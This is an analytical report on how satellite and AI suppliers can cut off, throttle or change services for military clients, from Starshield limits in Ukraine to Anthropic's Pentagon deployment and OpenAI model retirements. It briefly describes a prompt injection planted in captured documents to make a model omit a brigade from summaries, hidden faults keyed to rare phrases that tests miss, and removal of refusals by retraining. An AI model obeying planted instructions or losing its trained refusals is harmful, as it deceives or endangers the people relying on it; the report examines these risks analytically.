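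The Reuters and Journal accounts could both be right. A White House official might have sent the Pentagon a message while Musk, who had been talking to the administration, instructed his engineers. All the sources were anonymous, and American officials had an obvious interest in blaming Musk, but the evidence for October somewhat favours the view that he was responsible. A company that had only carried out a government order would have had less need to ask the White House afterwards to say they had coordinated. Musk has also defended limits on the use that the speed rule blocked, and the Journal reports that Trump eventually asked him to restore the service.

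There is hardly any evidence about the limit reported in November. SpaceX told Axios that reports of a change were false, according to *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield* (Cook, 2026). Kyiv said the company had given it a technical explanation. Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times they believed the limit was meant to pressure them during talks with Russia and the United States in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, but the only public support for this is the timing. On 1 December a NATO official said the alliance also found it very hard to establish who was making the decisions.

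An official inquiry might settle the matter. The Pentagon's inspector general rejected senators' request for one, but the Senate Foreign Relations Committee has asked for documents to be preserved (UNN's *Ukraine's contract for access to Starshield is nearing its end* (2026)).

### A contract at two removes

A contract would normally show who may restrict the service. Ukraine gets Starshield through the American government. According to Soha's *Kiev truy cập mạng Starshield của Mỹ*, the government decides who may use the system and SpaceX keeps it working. In 2024 the US Space Force signed a contract that gave Starshield access to 2,500 Starlink terminals already in Ukraine, in addition to 500 covered by an earlier contract worth about $40 million (Forsal's *Militarna sieć Muska ratunkiem dla Ukrainy*). Both contracts covered service through 2025.

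American and Ukrainian officials disagree about what has replaced them. Sienik said in November that Ukraine has a contract with the US government that expires in mid-2027, and that Kyiv wanted to start negotiating the next one (Stewart, *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says*). But on 2 December Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the Starshield contracts were not final and the system was not yet operating in Ukraine (Militarnyi, *Rubio*, 2026). He added that Starshield, unlike Starlink, was under American control.

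Rubio's account implies that Ukraine had no Starshield service to limit in October. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 contracts and with Musk's statement that month that the government decided any limits on Starshield. Rubio may have been thinking of a new contract or been badly briefed. Seven weeks after the first limit, the two governments did not publicly agree on whether the service existed.

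According to Sienik, Ukraine uses SpaceX's network but its contract is with Washington, so it would presumably have to complain to the US government, which would then have to enforce its own contract with SpaceX. Hegseth's remark about terms of service suggests that SpaceX may also be able to apply its commercial terms to anything that passes over Starlink satellites. If so, the government's ownership of Starshield protects its users less than Musk's statement implies. SpaceX has disputed the line between Starlink and Starshield before. Reuters reported that during the war with Iran, the company told the Pentagon that some users who paid about $5,000 per terminal for Starlink should have been buying Starshield at five times the price.

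### Bargaining with an unknown party

The day after he announced the November limit, Zelensky told his ministers to press the State Department, the Pentagon and SpaceX at the same time (UNN's *After the latest Starshield outages, the speed restriction remains in place* (2026)). He had little choice but to approach all three, because any of them might have been able to lift the limit and none would say it had imposed the limit.

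Trump wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries, which he blamed for high fuel prices before the November elections. His envoys had complained about the attacks at a meeting in Miami five days before the first limit. Musk had also criticised the refinery strikes, but the reason he later gave for the limit was that Ukraine was using his satellites to kill people. A pause in the refinery strikes might have ended the limit if the White House was behind it, but might have achieved nothing if Musk was acting on the reason he gave, because the refinery drones don't use his satellites.

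A limit on service gives less leverage when the client is unsure who ordered it, because the client is slower to make a concession that may go to the wrong party. As a rough calculation, suppose full service is worth *v* to Ukraine, what it would concede to the White House is worth *c*, and the chance that the White House can and will lift the limit in return is *p*. The concession is worth making only if *p* × *v* is greater than *c*. If Kyiv thinks the chance is one half, full service has to be worth more than twice what it gives up.

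Doubt about who gave the order does not weaken negative control. Ukrainian interceptors were equally slow whoever had given it. Denying responsibility also helps protect the person who gave the order, because allies and customers don't know whom to blame and the client risks retaliating against the wrong party. Zelensky thanked SpaceX for its service while criticising Musk's views on the war.

Kyiv's main remaining leverage was publicity. It worked in October, when the protests spread to American lawmakers, Trump intervened, and the limit ended after about ten days. Kyiv and its supporters protested again in November, but three weeks later a limit still applied over occupied land.

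### Starlink in Ukraine in 2022

In late September 2022, as Ukrainian troops advanced near Kherson, Elon Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut Starlink coverage there and in other areas that Russia had seized, according to three people interviewed by Reuters for a report in Mint, *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and the hexagons representing them went dark on the company's internal map.

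No government is known to have asked for the restriction. Reuters' sources believed Musk feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons if Ukraine advanced too far. Some American officials shared that fear. SpaceX called Reuters' report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it.

Ukrainian troops learned of the cut-off when their screens went blank. Reconnaissance drones lost contact, and long-range artillery could not aim properly. Two Ukrainian sources said that an attempt to surround Russian forces at Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine still recaptured Beryslav and Kherson later that autumn.

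According to TGRT Haber's *Elon Musk’tan savaşın dengesini değiştiren emir*, Ukrainian officials made frantic calls to the Pentagon and got no clear explanation. Ukraine then looked for alternatives to Starlink but kept using it because nothing else was as good or as quick to obtain. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it would itself buy Starlink service for Ukraine. This should have made it harder for Elon Musk to switch the service off, since he would be letting down his largest government customer. Events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that it helped less than its supporters hoped.

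### Maxar's satellite images in March 2025

In March 2025, by contrast, the US government publicly acknowledged restricting Ukraine's access to detailed satellite images from Maxar, an American company. Ukraine used the images to find Russian positions and check the results of its strikes, and got many of them through a US government programme that buys commercial images and shares them with partners. On 7 March Maxar confirmed that the government had temporarily suspended Ukraine's accounts in that programme. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran it, said it was following the administration's instructions on support for Ukraine.

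Users who depended on the American programme lost access to Maxar's images a week after Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office. Washington had already suspended military aid and intelligence sharing. Maxar said its other customers' programmes had not changed, so governments with their own contracts could still buy images of the same battlefields.

Ukraine had other sources, including a radar satellite that belonged to the Finnish company ICEYE and that a Ukrainian charity had paid for in 2022. France also said it was continuing to supply intelligence. But at talks in Saudi Arabia on 11 March, Kyiv agreed to Washington's request for a 30-day ceasefire, provided Russia did the same. The United States announced the same day that aid and intelligence would resume, and Ukraine regained access to the images soon afterwards.

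This looks like successful leverage, though the loss of the images accounts for only a small part of the result. Ukraine was also short of missiles and air-raid warnings, and it may have thought that Russia would refuse the ceasefire anyway. It helped Washington that Kyiv knew who had stopped the service, what that party wanted, and that the same party could restore it.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit in September 2025

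In the third case, Microsoft withdrew a service on its own authority and admitted doing so. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian telephone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Much of the material was in a data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military earlier that year and found no evidence of a breach. After the article, it hired outside lawyers to conduct another review.

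On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In its review, Microsoft did not open the client's files, which its privacy commitments protect. It relied on its own accounts, documents and messages, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. A cloud provider may therefore need months, and help from journalists, to discover what a military client is doing on its machines, whereas SpaceX could recognise a fast-moving terminal in seconds.

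Microsoft made its decision seven weeks after the article appeared. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and the newspaper's intelligence sources expected the unit to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli official said the decision had not damaged the military's capabilities. The official had reason to play down the effect, but the claim is plausible because the unit could use copied recordings equally well on another company's computers. It would still have had to rebuild any software that depended on Microsoft's AI services, a problem it shares with other clients of hosted AI models.

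Microsoft cut off some services to the Israeli military but continued to sell it others, including cyber security. The company lost part of one contract, and the decision pleased the employees and investors who had protested. The cut-off may also have worried other military clients, but unlike Ukraine, they could learn from a public statement which use had led to it and who had made the decision.

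## Where a military AI model runs and who can reach it

Microsoft could disable an Israeli unit's AI services because they ran on Microsoft's machines. If the unit had run the same models on its own machines, Microsoft could have cancelled the contract, but the models would have kept working. A developer's ability to stop a military from using its model therefore depends largely on which computers hold the weights and who has permission to log in to them.

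Military users have five main arrangements to choose from. The table shows what the developer can do in each.

| Where the model runs | Stop it? | Change it? | See its use? | Limit particular users? | How quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it has agreed not to look | Yes, account by account | Seconds to minutes |
| Commercial cloud | Yes, if it runs the service itself; otherwise through the cloud company | Same | Same | Same | Minutes, or as long as the cloud company takes |
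| Classified air-gapped cloud | No | Only by supplying a new model that the client approves | No | No | As long as testing and approval take |
| Weights held by the client | No, unless the software around them contains a lock | Only if the client installs a new version | No | No | Never, for a plain copy |
| Aboard a vehicle or weapon | Not without a data link or a built-in lock | When someone loads new software | Only from recordings the client shares | No | At the next connection or return to base |

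The answers for the classified cloud are based on court evidence about one developer, while those for vehicles and weapons are mostly inferred from how onboard computers work. A contract or an unusual technical design could change any of these answers.

### From a question to an answer

When a headquarters uses a model on the developer's servers, its software sends each question with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying account. A gateway computer looks up the key and checks which models the account may use, how many requests it has sent that minute and perhaps which country they come from. Filters may scan the text for forbidden subjects. The gateway then passes the question to the machines that hold the model's weights, and the answer returns by the same route.

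The developer can intervene at each of these points. If it cancels the key, the next question returns an error message. It can also leave the key working but lower the account's limit, say from 1,000 requests a minute to ten. An officer who tries a single question will find nothing wrong, but a staff using the model to sort 10,000 reports will wait almost 17 hours instead of ten minutes.

The developer can change the answers a client gets without any training, by adding hidden instructions to every question or by sending that client's traffic to a smaller, weaker model under the same name. The client would probably have to repeat the same test questions regularly to notice.

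Encryption protects the client's questions only while they cross the network. The developer can see them because its machines normally have to decrypt the text before the model can process it. Many business contracts forbid the developer to keep or read this text, but the client has little means of checking. Some newer chips can hide data from the company that operates them, but the client then has to trust the chip's maker.

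A developer can limit particular users only as precisely as its accounts separate them. If a defence ministry gives each brigade its own key, the developer can cut off one brigade. If all the brigades share an integrator's account, the developer sees one large customer and has to either cut off everyone or get the integrator to pick out the users the developer objects to.

### Commercial clouds and government platforms

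On a commercial cloud, control over a model depends on whether the developer or the cloud company runs it. A developer that rents machines and runs the service itself keeps all the powers it would have on its own servers, but the cloud company can also stop the service by turning off the machines. In other cases, the cloud company runs a copy of the model and sells access to its own customers. It then holds the accounts, keys and records, so the developer has to ask the cloud company to cut off a customer.

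An integrator can add another company to the chain of suppliers. Business Wire's *Anthropic Joins Palantir’s FedStart Program to Deploy Claude Application*, a press release from April 2025, announced that Palantir would help offer Claude to American agencies on Google's commercial cloud, which the government had already accredited for sensitive work. Anthropic, Palantir and Google could each presumably have interrupted the service, and an agency that lost access might not have known which company to contact.

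The client's own government may also be able to cut the connection, and U.S. agencies have done so without needing the developer's help. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The General Services Administration, which offers AI models to other agencies on a platform called USAi, told those agencies that it was suspending all of Anthropic's models immediately. Leaders of the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks to keep staff from reaching the company's tools. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a lawsuit that Anthropic brought against the government.

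A client can also run into limits that nobody set with it in mind. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its questions. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government until the agency could use the model for its work. The refusals did not arise from a dispute, but the agency still needed the developer's cooperation to resolve them.

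### Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public-sector business, wrote the most detailed public account of a model on classified networks for the California court in March 2026. The Pentagon had just labelled the company a supply chain risk, and government lawyers argued that it might turn Claude off or push a harmful update during a military operation. Anthropic's complaint described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the Pentagon's classified systems, so the company could have done serious damage if the lawyers had been right about its access.

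In a declaration quoted in WIRED's *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, Ramasamy wrote that Anthropic "does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'". He said Anthropic's staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to modify or disable a model, and cannot see the prompts or other data that military users enter. He also said the company could provide an update only if the government and its cloud provider approved. He did not name the provider, but WIRED identified it as Amazon Web Services (AWS).

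A later declaration by Ramasamy describes the process in more detail, and the California court summarised it in August. Anthropic's role in deployment ends once it provides the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The delivered model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it but can offer a replacement.

Pentagon testers and the cloud companies check a replacement model's security before the Pentagon approves it. They also give the model questions that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

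A client that cannot afford an air-gapped data centre can still keep the developer out by refusing it a login. On a connected network, a command works only if it comes from an account with the right permissions, and the client and its cloud provider decide who gets one. A mistake in setting those permissions could still let the developer in.

Claude Gov, the version that the Pentagon uses, includes a monitoring program that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the program cannot block prompts or affect the model's behaviour. On these networks, Anthropic therefore had only its contract, and any refusals it had trained into the model, to enforce its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It could not directly see whether the Pentagon complied.

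Anthropic could still hear about military use from other people. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the case against the company, complained that one of its executives, in a conversation with a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use, and Michael identified no step the company had taken to stop it. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the bans. Such a rule would have worked only if the Pentagon chose to call.

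Ramasamy works for the company whose conduct was in dispute, so his word alone would not settle the matter. But the Pentagon could check his claims on its own networks and offered no evidence against them, so the judge treated them as undisputed. In April, Axios' *Anthropic* reported that the company had made the same claims to a federal appeals court in Washington.

### What the declaration leaves open

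Ramasamy described Anthropic's access but did not address Amazon's. Whoever runs a data centre can normally turn off a machine, close a user's account or refuse to load a new model. Whether AWS staff can also read the prompts depends on how the Pentagon has divided permissions and encryption keys between its own administrators and Amazon's. Establishing the full extent of Amazon's access would require similar evidence from AWS or the Pentagon.

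In March the Pentagon told the court that it was working with cloud companies to make sure Anthropic's leaders could not make changes on their own. It may have suspected that they still could, or it may only have wanted to confirm that they could not. Either way, it was relying on the cloud companies to keep the developer out. That is reasonable for the Pentagon, which can sue an American cloud company in an American court. An ally that bought the same arrangement would be protected from the developer but would depend on another American company, which also has to obey Washington.

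The declaration also barely covers models that Anthropic has not yet delivered. Ramasamy wrote in March that the company could not alter the model's behaviour "before or during ongoing operations". This is plausible for a model the Pentagon has already installed, but Anthropic trains the next one and decides how it will behave. The government's lawyers eventually stopped claiming that the company could interfere during an operation. They argued instead that it might secretly change a model in advance to fit its own moral and political views.

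Tests may fail to find such a change. If a hidden fault affects one in every 100,000 questions that officers ask, a test of 10,000 such questions picked at random would miss it about 90 percent of the time. Testers are more likely to find the fault if it affects common tasks and they imitate those tasks, and less likely if someone has deliberately tied it to a rare phrase. The government presented no evidence that Anthropic had tampered with a model. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models, whose inner workings are just as hard to inspect.

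### Weights on the client's own machines

A client can go further and keep the weights itself, either by downloading a freely available model such as Nvidia's Nemotron or by negotiating for a private copy of a commercial one. A plain copy contains nothing that sends information to the developer or requires its permission to run. The licence may forbid certain uses, but to enforce this the developer would have to find out about a breach and then sue, possibly in the client's own courts.

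A developer can use the software around the weights to limit how long a client can run them. It can encrypt the files and supply a key that expires each year, or deliver them with a program that checks a licence before it starts. On an air-gapped network, the program can't contact the developer, but it can still read the computer's clock and stop on a date set before delivery. A client that wants independence from the developer therefore needs unencrypted weights and software that it can inspect and rebuild.

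Developers of the most capable models have good reasons to refuse to give a client a private copy. Someone could copy the files in minutes, and the developer could never recall them. A client without a private copy has to use openly available models, which may be weaker. It also needs its own chips and engineers, so it still depends on other companies, although chips it has already bought keep working if their maker stops selling to it.

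Palantir offers a version of this arrangement to government agencies. According to SecurityBrief US, Palantir's customers can run open models on air-gapped systems and keep refining them there with new data and operational feedback. The model's developer would then not be involved even in changing it. These are the vendors' own claims, and the agency would still depend on Palantir for the system around the model.

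A model aboard a drone or vehicle often has to work where jamming cuts the radio link, and it has to be small enough to run on the onboard computer. A model with seven billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes and fits on a modest one. Ground crew can load a new version at base, much as they load mission data into an F-35. The developer learns how the model performed only if the client sends back the recordings.

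Some drones run only a simple program on board and send their video to a larger model hosted elsewhere. These drones depend on both the hosted model and the satellite or radio link, so the supplier of either can stop them. A maker can also give a vehicle a remote update channel, like the one in a modern car. The vehicle might then be out of reach during a mission but open to changes as soon as it reconnects. Buyers need to ask who can send updates and whether the vehicle will start without them.

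### The order of 12 June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* (Miami Herald) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. The letter cited national security powers and required Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Within hours, Claude's website showed one of the models as unavailable. Late that evening, the company disabled both, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

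The US government ordered Anthropic to limit access to Mythos for foreigners, including those living in the United States. Anthropic cut off all customers, Americans included, to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It probably did so because an ordinary account records an email address and a means of payment but not the user's nationality. Blocking foreign countries would not have stopped foreigners in the United States from using the model.

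Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With such controls, American customers would keep their access the next time Washington cut off foreigners. A threat to cut off foreigners would then be easier to believe, because carrying it out would no longer take the service away from American businesses too.

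Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order. Export controls usually cover the transfer of sensitive technology, such as parts or drawings, but this order required American approval before a foreigner could even use the models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the requirement unprecedented and reported doubts about whether the law allows it. A foreign army would have been without the models while it waited for a court to decide.

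The order came on a Friday evening with no notice, and the suspension reportedly lasted about 18 days. It probably did less harm than a similar suspension would later in a model's life, because the two models were only days old and few organisations can have built much around them. The order named no other models, so customers could presumably return to an older version of Claude. An allied headquarters that had used one model every day for a year would have had much more to repair.

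Anthropic had no lawful way to keep serving foreign customers, but it did decide how to comply, and its American customers lost access as a result. The company had shown no wish to cut off governments. In March, even after the Pentagon had labelled it a risk, Amodei offered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* to keep supplying the Pentagon with models at a nominal price.

### OpenAI and Cursor

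OpenAI's threat to withdraw its models from Cursor was its own decision. Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among several developers' models. SpaceX, which also runs Starshield, completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in mid-August 2026. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), published on 28 August, announced that OpenAI intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the end date.

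OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns Twitter and xAI. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days, but said Cursor would get no new models during that time.

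Cursor's users had other options. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reported that users with OpenAI accounts could enter a personal API key and keep some access, though not every feature. OpenAI was cancelling its agreement with Cursor, but its agreements with those users would have continued. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that only about 5 percent of Cursor's customers relied on OpenAI and that Anthropic had promised more computing capacity for Claude on Cursor. By Hirschman's reasoning, a supplier that so few customers rely on has little leverage.

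The cut-off never happened. OpenAI announced a temporary extension of access on 12 November, but by the end of the month it had not said how long the extension would last, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). By then SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models in the tool and added its most advanced one, Astra. bdnews24's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the deal includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither company disclosed the price.

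OpenAI may have used the threat to get better terms. It had complained about how Musk's companies treated its contracts, and it got stricter rules, though nobody outside the companies knows how strict. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. The article relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. If those guesses are right, OpenAI had almost as much to lose from the break as SpaceX did.

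An army that gets its model through an integrator could face the same situation as Cursor's users did in August. Its integrator might be sold to an owner the developer distrusts, and the developer might have a contractual right to withdraw. The army can prepare by demanding long notice, the right to contract directly with the developer, or a copy of the weights in escrow, held by a third party that releases it if the supply stops.

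These terms would have been much less useful against the order of 12 June. Even the escrow copy might be unavailable if the third party holding it were also American, or if releasing the weights to a foreign army counted as an export. To protect itself from such an order, a foreign client would need to have the weights running on its own machines before the order arrived.

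## Model updates and the cost of going without them

A model on an army's own machines does not wear out, so it will translate an intercepted message as well in five years as it does today. But by then the enemy, the army's own equipment and other countries' models will have changed, and the army may want the developer's help to keep up.

### What a frozen model lacks

Security fixes are probably the first thing a client would miss. Some faults lie in the ordinary software that runs the model. Much of that software is open source, so the client's engineers or another company can repair it. Faults in the model itself are harder to repair. In a prompt injection, for example, someone hides instructions in a document to get the model to follow them instead of its user's. An enemy could plant such a document among papers it expects the client to capture, with an instruction to leave a certain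 brigade out of any summary. If the trick works on a model that no longer gets updates, it will keep working on every copy until someone changes the model or filters its input. If anybody can download the model, the enemy can also test the trick on its own copy first.

New enemy tactics matter more for some models than others. A language model's training data stops at some date, but a headquarters can include this morning's reports in the prompt, so it doesn't need the developer to update the model when a brigade moves. A model that recognises vehicles in drone video can't learn from a written report. If the enemy covers its launchers with a new kind of netting, the model may miss them until someone collects and labels pictures of the netting and retrains the model on them. The client is likely to have the best pictures, and if it also has the weights and a few skilled people, it may not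 need the developer for the retraining.

New equipment causes similar problems. A better thermal camera produces images unlike those the model was trained on, and replacements for failed chips may need newer software to run the same weights.

The client may also want an update because other countries have better models. Their progress does not reduce what the client's own model can do, so its translations, for example, get no worse. But in breaking into computer networks and defending them, the two sides compete directly, so an older model may lose to a newer one.

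### The Pentagon's 30 days

In January 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). "The Department cannot be working off models that are months or years old," he wrote. He told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to set up a delivery schedule with vendors that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". He also made this a primary criterion for future model purchases.

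The order requires the office to make a change of model possible within 30 days, but it does not require any unit to adopt every new model. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for defence contractors, describes the requirement in the same terms. The 30 days run from public release, so the deadline does not cover a developer's best model if the developer keeps it private.

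Keeping up with new models is demanding. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and by October it had also released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. A headquarters that adopted each one would have had to change models and run new tests about every two months. Hegseth named testing and certification among the "blockers" he wanted removed, and he gave a board that meets monthly the power to waive requirements not set by statute. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not behave exactly as people intended.

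The 30-day standard makes the Pentagon more dependent on a steady flow of new models, because a year-old model now counts as a failure even if it still works. Hegseth partly offset this by telling programme managers to insist on modular designs, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. If they succeed, the Pentagon can take its next model from any developer that is still supplying it. An ally that has built everything around one developer would not have that choice.

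### How a developer withdraws a version

On 14 October 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and its programming tool Codex, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's notices. The model was less than eight months old. At launch, in *Introducing GPT-5.5*, OpenAI had advertised state-of-the-art coding at half the cost of competing models.

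The retirement did not affect customers who use the API, the interface through which other software sends questions to a model. An integrator would normally connect a military system this way, so the system could have kept using GPT-5.5. But OpenAI removes models from the API too. In *Deprecations*, it promises at least six months' notice for its main models and three for specialised variants, but it may remove a preview model with two weeks' notice. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI told customers that it would remove GPT-5 from the API on 11 December, sixteen months after the model's release in August 2025.

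OpenAI reserves the right to act faster for safety or compliance reasons. Compliance could presumably include obeying an order from the US government like the one Anthropic received in June.

Notice can be much shorter in OpenAI's own products. On 31 July the company gave Codex users who sign in with a ChatGPT account one month to stop using GPT-5.4. They had to update default settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks, and could easily have overlooked a task that a colleague had set up months earlier. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users only 15 days' notice before removing GPT-4o in February (OpenAI, 2026). It had withdrawn that model once before but restored it after some paying users asked for more time, so customers have some influence. Businesses can switch older models back on, but only for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

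When OpenAI retires a hosted model, any version that a client has trained further on its own material stops working too. OpenAI also planned to close its Evals platform, where customers ran their own tests of its models, on 30 November 2026. A client that wants to compare next year's model with this year's should keep the test questions and answers on its own machines.

Codex users can also connect the tool to other companies' models instead of relying on OpenAI's, according to OpenAI's *Codex Models*. They can use either of two standard interfaces, but OpenAI intends to drop one.

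These terms are for ordinary customers, and none of the retirements was a hostile act. A defence ministry can negotiate longer support. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated computing capacity. It can also treat groups of customers differently. In October 2026 it stopped affected business customers from creating new custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular job. It exempted workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security scheme for cloud services.

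### A model frozen at cut-off

Suppose a developer stops supplying a client that holds a copy of the world's best model, while other developers keep improving theirs at a steady pace. After *t* months, the client is *t* months behind the best available models. It can limit the gap by switching to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average.

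A client that could switch instantly would therefore never be more than about four months behind. In practice it has to rebuild workflows and retrain users first. If this takes *s* months, the open-weight model is already 4 + *s* months behind when it enters service. The client's lag is then roughly

min(*t*, 4 + *s*) months.

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines the results of many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one score. Epoch has estimated that frontier models gain 14 to 15 points a year, which is about 1.2 points a month, or about 5 points in four months. The table assumes that switching takes three months and that the client then keeps installing newer open-weight models, always three months late.

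| Months since cut-off | Lag if it keeps the frozen model | Lag if it switches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month (about 1 point) | 1 month (about 1 point) |
| 4 | 4 months (about 5 points) | 4 months (about 5 points) |
| 7 | 7 months (8 to 9 points) | 7 months (8 to 9 points) |
| 12 | 12 months (14 to 15 points) | 7 months (8 to 9 points) |
| 24 | 24 months (28 to 30 points) | 7 months (8 to 9 points) |

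Switching to an open-weight model makes no difference for the first seven months, because open-weight models don't match the frozen model until month 4 and the client needs another three months to put one into service. In a 90-day war, the client would keep its frozen model and end up three or four points behind. In a long war, its lag would level off, whereas an air force without spare parts keeps losing aircraft.

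Epoch's own figures suggest a somewhat larger lag. It put the average gap between open-weight and closed models at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, although four months of average progress is worth only 5. The lag in months is the time since the release of a closed model as good as today's best open-weight model, whereas the gap in points is the distance to the best closed model now, which may have just jumped ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index. In June the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60.

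At Epoch's average rate, 8 points is six to seven months of progress. With that figure instead of four months, a client that needs three months to switch would end up almost ten months behind.

Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that test scores may understate open-weight models' abilities, because testers often run them through outside hosting companies that may run them badly.

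### From benchmark points to a battlefield

An 8-point difference on a general index does not translate into lost battles or missed targets. A staff whose old model is well connected to its own reports and databases may well do better than one whose new model is poorly connected.

Cyber operations are the military field with the best public figures on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026, and about seven months for a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built furniture.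 These figures cannot be applied directly to choosing targets or planning supply routes.

The best open-weight models in the cyber comparisons come from two Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek. An army that refuses to use Chinese models would fall further behind than the table suggests, at least until a developer it trusts publishes an equally good open-weight model.

In a war, the relevant comparison may also be with the enemy's model rather than the frontier. If the enemy relies on the same open-weight models, the client catches up as soon as it has switched to them, however far ahead the best American model is.

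### An update can change what the model will do

Updates also give the developer power over the model's behaviour. In May 2026 OpenAI changed how GPT-5.5 Instant writes, both in ChatGPT and in the API, without changing the model's name. In October it made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for free users but left the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers as it was. Both changes were harmless, but two customers of a hosted service, or one customer in different months, can get different behaviour from a model with the same name. Customers can reduce this problem by requesting a dated version where the developer offers one.

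Restrictions built into a model work without a hosted service. The developer creates them by training the model on many examples of requests it should decline, adjusting its weights until a refusal becomes the most probable answer to similar requests. The restrictions are stored in the same weights that let the model translate or write code, so there is no separate list of forbidden subjects for an engineer to find and delete.

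Restrictions built into a model are a clumsier means of control than a hosted service. SpaceX could impose a speed limit on Ukraine overnight and later lift it. The developer of a model on an air-gapped network has to choose its restrictions before delivery, without knowing which war the client will fight, and cannot tighten or relax them afterwards. The model cannot reliably check who is asking or whether they are telling the truth. An officer may get around a refusal by rewording the question, and the model may refuse a colleague's ordinary question.

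The Department of War said in its January memorandum that it must use models free from usage policies that could limit lawful military applications, and ordered "any lawful use" language for its contracts. Such a contract does not change a model's weights, so someone still has to train a version that refuses less. A client that can modify the weights may be able to do this without the developer, since researchers have repeatedly removed most refusals from open-weight models with a modest amount of extra training. This training can damage the model's other abilities, and the licence for a closed model may forbid it.

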